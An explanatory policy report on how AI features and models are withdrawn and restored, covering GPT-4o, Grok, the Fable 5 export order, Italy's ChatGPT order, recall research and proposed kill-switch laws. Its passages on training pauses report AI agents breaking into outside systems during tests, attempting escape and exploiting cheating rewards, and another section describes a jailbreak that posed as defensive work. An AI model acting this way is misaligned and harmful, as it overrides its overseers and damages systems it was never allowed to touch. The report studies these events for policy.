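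In July 2026, Meta withdrew a feature that let people generate images by tagging public Instagram accounts (Miller, 2026, *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*). Lacsina, in *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash*, attributes the decision to privacy concerns and criticism on social media. Meta said the feature had "missed the mark", the same phrase Google had used about Gemini. But Gemini had produced pictures that Google didn't want, whereas critics of the Instagram tool objected to what Meta had designed it to do. Meta could have addressed their objection by changing whose pictures people could use, for example by asking account owners first, but not by making the images more accurate.

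### GPT-4o returns by popular demand

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. This was an ordinary retirement, since OpenAI intended GPT-5 to replace the older model. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they missed its warmth. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and it returned within a week.

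The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was not the update it had rolled back in April, but OpenAI's own tests suggested that it was still more sycophantic than its replacement, GPT-5. On prompts designed to provoke flattery, GPT-4o had given sycophantic answers 14.5 per cent of the time, compared with less than 6 per cent for GPT-5. OpenAI hadn't removed GPT-4o for being unsafe, so it had no particular reason to offer new evidence of the model's safety when it restored it, and it offered none.

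Users' demand for a feature is relevant to whether it should return, but it isn't evidence that the feature is safe. Users lose more when a popular feature stays off, so its maker can reasonably accept a somewhat higher probability that a fault persists. Demand for a flattering chatbot is also a doubtful measure of its benefit, because some users may want it back for the flattery. OpenAI had already made a similar mistake in April, when it took users' approval as a sign that the update was good for them.

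The model's final retirement is harder to classify. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, though that probably meant hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. By then several families had sued the company, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides. Low use alone would explain the retirement, but the lawsuits would have given OpenAI another reason.

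### Pauses in training

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic suspended some of their research, and both described what had to change before it resumed. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real computer systems during tests. The pauses affected only training and testing, so customers lost no existing products.

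OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. The company required stronger barriers between the models and the internet, wider monitoring, and more evidence that models behaved as intended throughout training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, once the new safety and security requirements were in place.

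One of OpenAI's new rules comes closer to an explicit suspension threshold than anything the makers of the four consumer features published. When the monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts several teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Unresolved uncertainty therefore leads to a suspension, whereas NHTSA let possible defects with a red rating wait for months without opening an investigation. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

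Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train, for about a month. Some of these tasks rewarded models for cheating. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated each one only after fixing it. Each repaired environment also needed a new certificate before it could be used in another training run.

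After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks and built a classifier to detect models trying to escape. By the end of August most training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier. Because Anthropic brought environments back one at a time, it didn't have to keep them all off until it had solved the hardest cases. The process still depended on reviewers' judgement, and Anthropic found that they had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for too long.

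OpenAI also published a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. The test gave models very hard or impossible tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests when running without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is much better evidence than Google or Apple offered, because it measures the fault behind the break-in and compares two models. But it shows only how Astra behaves in similar situations.

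Despite the August measures, OpenAI paused training again in September because of the agents that had entered government websites, less than a month after restarting the large run. The second pause suggests that the company had not yet brought the wider problem under control, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI had resumed too early, since those agents may have had nothing to do with the restarted run. Adler had already told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the industry needed predictable, verifiable limits on its pace instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down", and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

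### What companies keep to themselves

Companies choose which of their withdrawals to publish and how much to explain. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. These became public only because OpenAI published a longer account a few days later. If the company had stopped at Sunday night's change to the system prompt, users might never have known it had found a fault.

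Anthropic's pauses also weren't public at first, so anyone counting pauses in mid-August would probably have missed them. At that time, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Just over two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training and testing after the July incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported. The two statements needn't conflict, because the pauses covered only part of its work.

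The public record therefore overrepresents faults that users can see and photograph. If a company quietly removes a feature before anyone complains, the removal may never become public, even though the company acted sooner than Apple or Meta did. As with drugs, the record also omits most suspected faults that companies investigated but decided not to act on, so nobody can calculate how often weak evidence leads to a withdrawal.

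## AI systems withdrawn by government order

When a government orders a company to withdraw an AI product, officials rather than the company decide how much evidence of harm is needed and when the repair is good enough, often with less technical knowledge than the company has. An Italian order took ChatGPT offline in Italy in 2023, and three Southeast Asian governments blocked Elon Musk's chatbot Grok in January 2026. The most disruptive case so far came in June 2026, when a US order led Anthropic to switch off its model Claude Fable 5 for everyone.

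### Fable 5's first three days

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that checked requests and answers. When these detected a question about a dangerous subject such as hacking, they passed it to an older model, Opus 4.8.

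This arrangement works only if the safeguards hold. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak does so across a wide range of dangerous tasks. Uren (2026) explains in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* that a universal jailbreak would give everybody with access to Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic said testers had found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of work before the launch, but that somebody probably would eventually. It also expected narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour.

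Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got past some of the safeguards within days. They presented a request as routine defensive work, and Fable 5 identified software weaknesses it should have declined to look for. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they urged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning.

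On Friday, officials told Anthropic to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls on them. By about 10 p.m., neither model was available to anyone.

### Why a ban on foreigners became a shutdown

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own staff. Export law treats passing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. The letter didn't mention American users, but Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the requirement meant it had to disable the models for all customers. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and Lutnick had threatened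 criminal and civil penalties.

In Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*, Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor and former White House adviser, said that officials had wanted to block everyone, including Americans. Swire was inferring their motive, but the order of events supports him. Officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw the models completely a few hours before the letter arrived, and they could impose export controls the same day.

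The order's legal basis is doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Yet the Commerce Department had consistently advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving a copy, was not an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein finds the legal authority plausible but calls the letter "standardless" and the technical facts contested. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

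### Conflicting accounts of the warning

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had and whether it refused to act. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. Sacks presented this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is partly second-hand.

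An unnamed official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything. One official told Axios the administration had spent hours early Friday trying to persuade Anthropic. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, and cited a national security threat without explaining it.

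Accounts of the weeks before Fable 5's launch also conflict. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official who said the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who said the government had tested and approved the model.

Most of these people are anonymous and all have a side to defend, but their accounts agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 on Friday and that Anthropic kept it online until the letter came. If the deadline was 90 minutes, it seems unfair to call this a refusal to fix the fault, since Anthropic took more than two weeks to return with a repair. But Anthropic could have paused Fable 5 for a few days while it argued its case. Its customers would still have had Opus 4.8, just as ChatGPT users had an older version of GPT-4o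 to go back to in 2025.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic argued from the start that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that nobody could release a new model if every company had to meet that standard. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later reported the company's own tests of Amazon's finding. In those tests, many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested on the single exploit could reproduce it. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model that a foreign intelligence service could already run on its own computers.

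Outsiders reached similar conclusions, which matters because a company's tests of its own product deserve some suspicion. Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told CyberScoop (*Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*) that the researchers had shown only the ordinary work of finding, fixing and testing flaws, which defenders need. More than 100 security professionals then signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that models like Mythos were "quite good" at attacking software but "not uniquely good".

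Some security specialists criticized the letter or Anthropic's response. SC Media quotes Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security start-up, as saying that the letter contradicted itself and that most defenders couldn't get Mythos anyway. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran, opposed the order but accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat. Uren thought Anthropic had been foolish to brush off the government's concern and should have agreed to reassess its safeguards. Uren would still have preferred a formal assessment to a system that relied on phone calls from Amazon's chief executive.

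Anthropic assessed only what this breach had exposed, while the administration considered a broader risk. An official told Axios that other models weren't a comparable threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. On this view, any breach is a warning, and the risk to assess is everything Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed completely.

Anthropic had predicted that people would find narrow jailbreaks in Fable 5, as they do in every model. If somebody was almost certain to find one whether or not a universal jailbreak existed, the discovery should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk of a universal one. The speed of the discovery is slightly more worrying. Officials told Fox Business that the workaround had opened up the model's full hacking abilities, which would have justified much more alarm, but the government published nothing to support this. The public evidence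 favours Anthropic's description of the jailbreak.

### A return in two steps

Mythos 5 came back first. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use it, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). More than 100 American institutions regained access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list of institutions at any time. The letter didn't mention Fable 5.

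This restricted return was odd if the jailbreak was the problem. Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, so its users had much less need of a jailbreak. The order makes more sense if officials were worried mainly about who could use the model, since they could check a list of 100 American organisations but not the general public.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. He cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users. Anthropic had made several changes and promises by then, and it restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

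#### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases and that the rest may yield information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic did not publish how many attempts this figure is based on, or how well the classifier blocks variations on the technique, which a determined attacker would try. At a 99 per cent block rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once, although monitoring might catch them first.

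Anthropic admitted that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding but gave no rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many harmless requests it blocks for each dangerous one. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports Moussouris's earlier warning that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. The 99 per cent figure suggests that she was wrong about the specific technique, but she was right that a fix would have a drawback.

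When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had found in tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit. The classifier therefore closed a gap in Fable 5's safeguards but did not make the capability described in Amazon's report much harder to obtain.

#### Testing and promises

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models, examined both the old and the new safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". An outside test is better evidence than any of the companies in the previous section offered when they brought a feature back. But if CAISI thought the old safeguards were strong too, its findings weaken the case for the order.

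Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, tell it quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity. These commitments may prevent another dispute, but they didn't make the version of Fable 5 that returned on 1 July any safer.

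#### Which concern the changes answered

Officials and news reports had given several reasons for the order, and the changes matched them unevenly.

| Concern | What had changed publicly by 1 July |
|---|---|
| Amazon's technique got past Fable 5's safeguards | A new classifier blocked it in over 99 per cent of cases |
| Military-intelligence users in China or Russia might get the models | Anthropic announced no new checks on foreign users |
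| A China-linked group might already have used Mythos | Neither side published a finding |
| The government needed time to strengthen its own defences | Eighteen days had passed, with no announcement that the work was done |
| Anthropic wasn't taking warnings seriously | It promised earlier access, faster reporting and round-the-clock monitoring of jailbreak reports |

Only the first concern has an answer backed by measurements. The second, access by foreign nationals, was the legal basis for the order, yet foreign users got Fable 5 back at the same time as Americans. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was unclear how the changes addressed this concern. The classifier would reduce it a little by limiting what any user can do, but according to Anthropic's tests, users could get the same help elsewhere.

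The suspicion about China came from a Semafor report. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes that Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had, and that Anthropic said officials hadn't raised Chinese access with it. An official had told Axios on the first day that the model should stay locked down until the government's own defences were stronger, which might take a few weeks. If that was the real reason for the suspension, the government could have ended it whatever Anthropic did.

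Restoring trust between Anthropic and the government may have mattered as much as fixing the model. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Amodei took a hands-off role in the later talks, which reduced friction. Relations had been bad since the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5's release. If so, Amazon's report gave officials an occasion to act on an existing worry, which fixing one jailbreak would not have resolved.

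### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, issued an order against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023. Ten days earlier, a bug had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The order mentioned the leak but was based on broader grounds. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, and the Garante saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal information to train the model. ChatGPT also gave false information about real people, and OpenAI didn't check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

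The Garante's president issued the order alone as an urgent measure, without first hearing from OpenAI. The order temporarily barred the company from processing the data of people in Italy and gave it 20 days to report what it had done in response. OpenAI couldn't run a chatbot for people in Italy without processing their data, so it blocked access from the country. As with Fable 5, an order that restricted one aspect of a service shut down the whole service, though only in one country.

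OpenAI's executives met the Garante by video within a week. On 11 April the Garante set out what the company had to do by the end of the month for the suspension to be lifted:

- publish a clear notice about how it used personal data, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
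- let people object to the use of their data, and ask for false information to be corrected or, if that was impossible, deleted;
- ask users their age before letting them in.

The Garante gave OpenAI later deadlines for a proper age-verification system and a public information campaign. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, four weeks after blocking it.

These were the clearest conditions for return in any of the three cases. Anyone could check whether OpenAI had published a notice or added an age question. But most of the conditions specified actions, and the Garante didn't require OpenAI to show that the actions had worked. A 12-year-old could get past the age question by lying. OpenAI said it couldn't yet correct the model's false statements about people, so it offered deletion instead. It had also trained its models on the disputed data, and the service returned without a decision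 on whether that had been lawful.

In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and failed to report the March 2023 leak to the regulator. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The fine was a separate decision from the 2023 order, so its annulment doesn't show that the order was a mistake. But after three years of proceedings, there was still no firm ruling on the main ground for taking ChatGPT offline.

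### The blocks on Grok

Grok belongs to Musk's company xAI and is built into his social network, X. From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them appear undressed or in sexual poses. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. Unlike Amazon's report, the victims' pictures were direct evidence of misuse, so officials didn't need to estimate whether it might happen.

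Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called sexual deepfakes made without consent a serious violation of human rights. Malaysia blocked it the next day. Its regulator had sent X and xAI formal notices on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards, but judged their replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report abuse after the harm was done. The Philippines blocked Grok a few days later.

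X had begun to change the feature before Indonesia acted. On 9 January it limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could abuse the tool but did not make the tool safer. On 14 January it announced that it would stop Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Britain's regulator had opened an investigation two days earlier, and California's attorney general opened another that day, so the change can't be attributed to the Asian blocks alone.

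The Philippines restored access to Grok within about a week, after xAI promised to remove the image-manipulation function there. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, saying that X had added further safeguards. Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X sent a letter describing what it had done. Indonesia called its decision conditional and said it would block Grok again if it found more violations. None of the three countries published test results showing how often Grok still produced such images.

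Figures from a campaign group and from Reuters suggest that the governments should have asked for measurements. The campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. After X announced restrictions on Grok, Reuters reporters tested it with photographs of themselves and colleagues, telling it that the people shown had not consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January.

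The reporters worked in Britain and the United States and used Grok's private chat, while its public account on X seemed to have improved, so their results don't prove that X broke its promises in Malaysia or Indonesia. But the second round of testing took place only days before Indonesia's decision, and a similar test from Jakarta would have taken an afternoon. A regulator can reproduce a visible fault like this one itself, so it has little reason to accept a letter instead.

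### How the orders compare

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | ChatGPT in Italy | Grok in Southeast Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated grounds | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Breaches of data protection law, no age checks | Sexual images of real people without consent |
| Evidence the authority published | None | Legal findings, little technical evidence | No test results, but the images were public |
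| Notice before the order | Hours, by telephone | None | Eight days in Malaysia, with two written notices |
| Right of reply | Calls that day, meetings afterwards | 20 days to respond, after the order | Written replies before the block in Malaysia |
| Conditions of return | None published | Published list with deadlines | "Effective safeguards", undefined |
| Time until return | 14 days for some Mythos 5 users, 19 for Fable 5 | Four weeks | About one to three weeks |

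None of the three governments handled every part of the process well. Malaysia gave the companies a fair chance to act before it blocked Grok, and their weak replies strengthened its case. Italy gave no notice but told OpenAI within two weeks exactly what to do. The US government gave neither a fair chance to act first nor exact instructions, though the return of Fable 5 involved more technical testing than the other two returns.

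The government could reasonably keep some details secret, because publishing a working jailbreak helps attackers, but that didn't justify withholding the standard it applied. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter dated 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick what threshold of evidence he had used, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what criteria would decide when access was restored. Lutnick could have answered all three questions without describing the jailbreak technique. California's regulator likewise gave Cruise no measurable standard when it suspended the company's driverless permits in 2023.

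Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order at a hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on an evaluation of the model's risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. He also said the order hadn't gone through the review by other departments that licence applications receive, and hadn't needed to.

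All three sets of orders also withdrew much more than the faulty part. The Asian governments blocked all of Grok because of its image editing, and Italians lost ChatGPT even for uses unrelated to children or false claims about real people. The American order was prompted by a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, but it also took Mythos 5 away from about 200 organisations, many of which were using it to repair their own software. A maker can usually switch off one function and leave the rest running, as Google did with Gemini's pictures of people. A government that can only block a website, forbid the use of data or require an export licence has to rely on the maker to switch off a single function, and in June 2026 the American government and the maker had stopped trusting each other.

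## Whether withdrawal should be voluntary or compulsory

A company can withdraw an AI feature on its own initiative, or a government can order it to, but many withdrawals fall in between. Tesla's recall of Autopilot was legally voluntary, but Tesla filed it more than two years into a federal investigation and eight weeks after officials had told the company their concerns. Any comparison of voluntary and compulsory withdrawal has to account for how much pressure the company was under.

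### Degrees of pressure

| Degree | What the authority has done | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | Nothing yet | OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o |
| Under investigation | Started gathering evidence | Waymo's new school bus software in 2025 |
| Negotiated | Told the maker what it wants, and the maker has agreed | Tesla's Autopilot recall |
| Ordered | Compelled the maker to act | Italy's order against ChatGPT |

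In law, a withdrawal usually counts as voluntary unless it is ordered. Some researchers define the word more narrowly. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (Astvansh, Wang and Wei, 2022) counts a recall as voluntary only if the company begins it without intervention by the safety regulator, which would exclude the Waymo and Tesla recalls. Official totals of "voluntary" recalls can therefore make companies look more willing to act than they are.

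Even a withdrawal that no regulator ordered may not be entirely voluntary. Astvansh, Wang and Wei argue that bad news coverage makes managers expect more damage to the company's reputation if they don't recall a product. Apple's suspension of its news summaries fits that description, since no regulator had ordered it but the BBC had been complaining for a month.

### What studies of car recalls show

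Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?*, compared recalls started by NHTSA with those started by manufacturers, using data on the six largest carmakers from 1980 to 1998. Manufacturers were more likely to start inexpensive recalls. NHTSA tended to start larger ones that involved less hazardous defects, older models and financially weak companies.

This suggests that a regulator's power matters most where the maker has little to gain from acting. Recalling an old model, for example, costs money and protects few future sales. The result for financially weak companies is harder to interpret, because they may put off expensive repairs, or NHTSA may prefer to confront companies that can't afford a long dispute.

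Eilert and colleagues found that makers took longer to recall products with severe defects, but their sample left out recalls that never needed an investigation, so their result needn't contradict the finding on hazards.

A simple comparison can't show how makers would behave if nobody could order a recall, because makers know that NHTSA can. In *Essays on Product Recall Decision and Effect*, Singh (2021) modelled recalls as a game in which the carmaker and the regulator each decide partly on what they expect the other to do. After allowing for the type of defect and product, Singh found that makers act early because they expect the regulator to act. If so, some voluntary recalls happen only because compulsory ones are possible, and a government that gave up its power to order recalls would probably see fewer voluntary recalls too.

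China may offer a partial test. In a preliminary study, *Do multinationals discriminate?*, Geng and Shi (2024) conclude that carmakers there recall too few defective vehicles. In their model, government regulation plays a critical role in the decision to recall.

Lobbying can also influence regulators. Singh found that each additional $417,014 a carmaker spent on lobbying was associated with one fewer voluntary recall, and that the regulator's decisions tended to favour companies that lobbied. Lobbying may not have caused the whole difference, because companies that spend more on it differ in other ways that statistical methods may not fully adjust for. But the result suggests that political influence can weaken both voluntary and compulsory recalls.

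The threat of a recall can also lead a maker to hide a defect. Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang, in *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects*, note that US officials caught both Toyota and General Motors concealing faults to avoid huge recalls. They study whether it matters that NHTSA, unlike its British counterpart, announces every investigation while it is still under way. An announcement warns drivers early, but it also brings the maker bad publicity before anyone has established a defect, which gives the maker a reason to hide possible defects from the regulator.

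### Who can order a withdrawal now

#### The European Union

Article 20 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, to act without waiting for an order. If the provider has reason to think that the system breaks the Act's rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

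This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to most stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as toys.

Article 79 allows national authorities to act when the maker doesn't. An authority with sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't, the authority can ban or withdraw the system in its own country. Other member states and the European Commission then normally have three months to object. If none of them does, the measure counts as justified.

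Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it will be much less useful until the postponed duties for high-risk systems take effect. An authority can't easily find that a system has broken requirements that don't yet apply, so for now it has to rely mainly on other parts of the Act, such as the bans on certain uses of AI.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any promises the provider offers binding, so a negotiated solution can become compulsory. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

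Article 93 oddly sets a more explicit standard of evidence for reducing a risk than for withdrawing a model, the more severe measure. The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk before it asks for measures to reduce that risk. For withdrawal, the article sets only the general condition that the request be necessary and appropriate, although EU law's general requirement of proportionality would still limit such a request.

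#### The United States

The US has no general law on withdrawing an AI model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that lawmakers had not agreed on a federal framework, which left AI to state laws and general statutes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can act against AI in cars, the Food and Drug Administration against AI in medical devices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023, the FTC reached a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

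The government has relied on voluntary arrangements for the most capable models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to let the government test their models' hacking abilities up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Bill Needs to Be Passed This Year*. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of the law unprecedented.

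It is uncertain whether the government could do the same again. Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop other controlled items. An essay in Harvard Law Review's online series on executive power objects that the June letter required a licence for the models themselves, and didn't mention individual answers or identify any such items. The Commerce Department ended the controls before a court settled the question.

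The best-known state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, deal mainly with public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. State agencies have stronger powers over particular products. For example, driverless cars need a licence to operate on California's roads. A state that wanted a chatbot withdrawn would probably have to ask a court to order it.

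### Bills before Congress

Two proposals from 2026 would create a specific power to stop an AI model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security issue an order before hearing objections. Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, would require the government to persuade a court first.

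| | June 2026 export controls | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What they must find | No published standard | That a "covered incident" has occurred | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk |
| When the maker can object | Calls on the day, talks afterwards | Petition within 48 hours after the order | In court, before the model is blocked |
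| Could it have stopped Fable 5? | It did | Probably not | Probably not, on the public evidence |

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose computing would cost more than $100 million. These companies would have to be able to cut off individual users or shut down the whole system. After a covered incident, the department could order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of what happened. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

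Covered incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The bill also covers systems that conceal their abilities from monitors, interfere with a shutdown, or pursue a goal their developer didn't intend, even if they cause no harm. A system that altered one of its safety restrictions without permission could qualify, even if engineers fixed the problem within the hour.

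In other respects the bill is narrow. Officials can't issue an order on a credible warning alone, because the incident must already have occurred. Fable 5's jailbreak might not qualify, because people had talked the model into doing what they asked. The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Lieu introduced it days after news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, but that happened during an internal evaluation, so the exclusion might cover it. Officials could argue that a test is no longer a test once it reaches another company's computers, but the bill should make clear whether the exclusion applies.

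The department would also have little need to justify itself in public. It would report to Congress on each order, but non-public information from the company would be exempt from freedom of information requests. If a company asked for reconsideration and the department didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could go to a federal appeals court, but the bill gives the order no expiry date.

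#### Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's draft bill, only a court could suspend a model, and only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that these thresholds mirror those in California's AI laws.

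Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would judge every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or independent evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft bill doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

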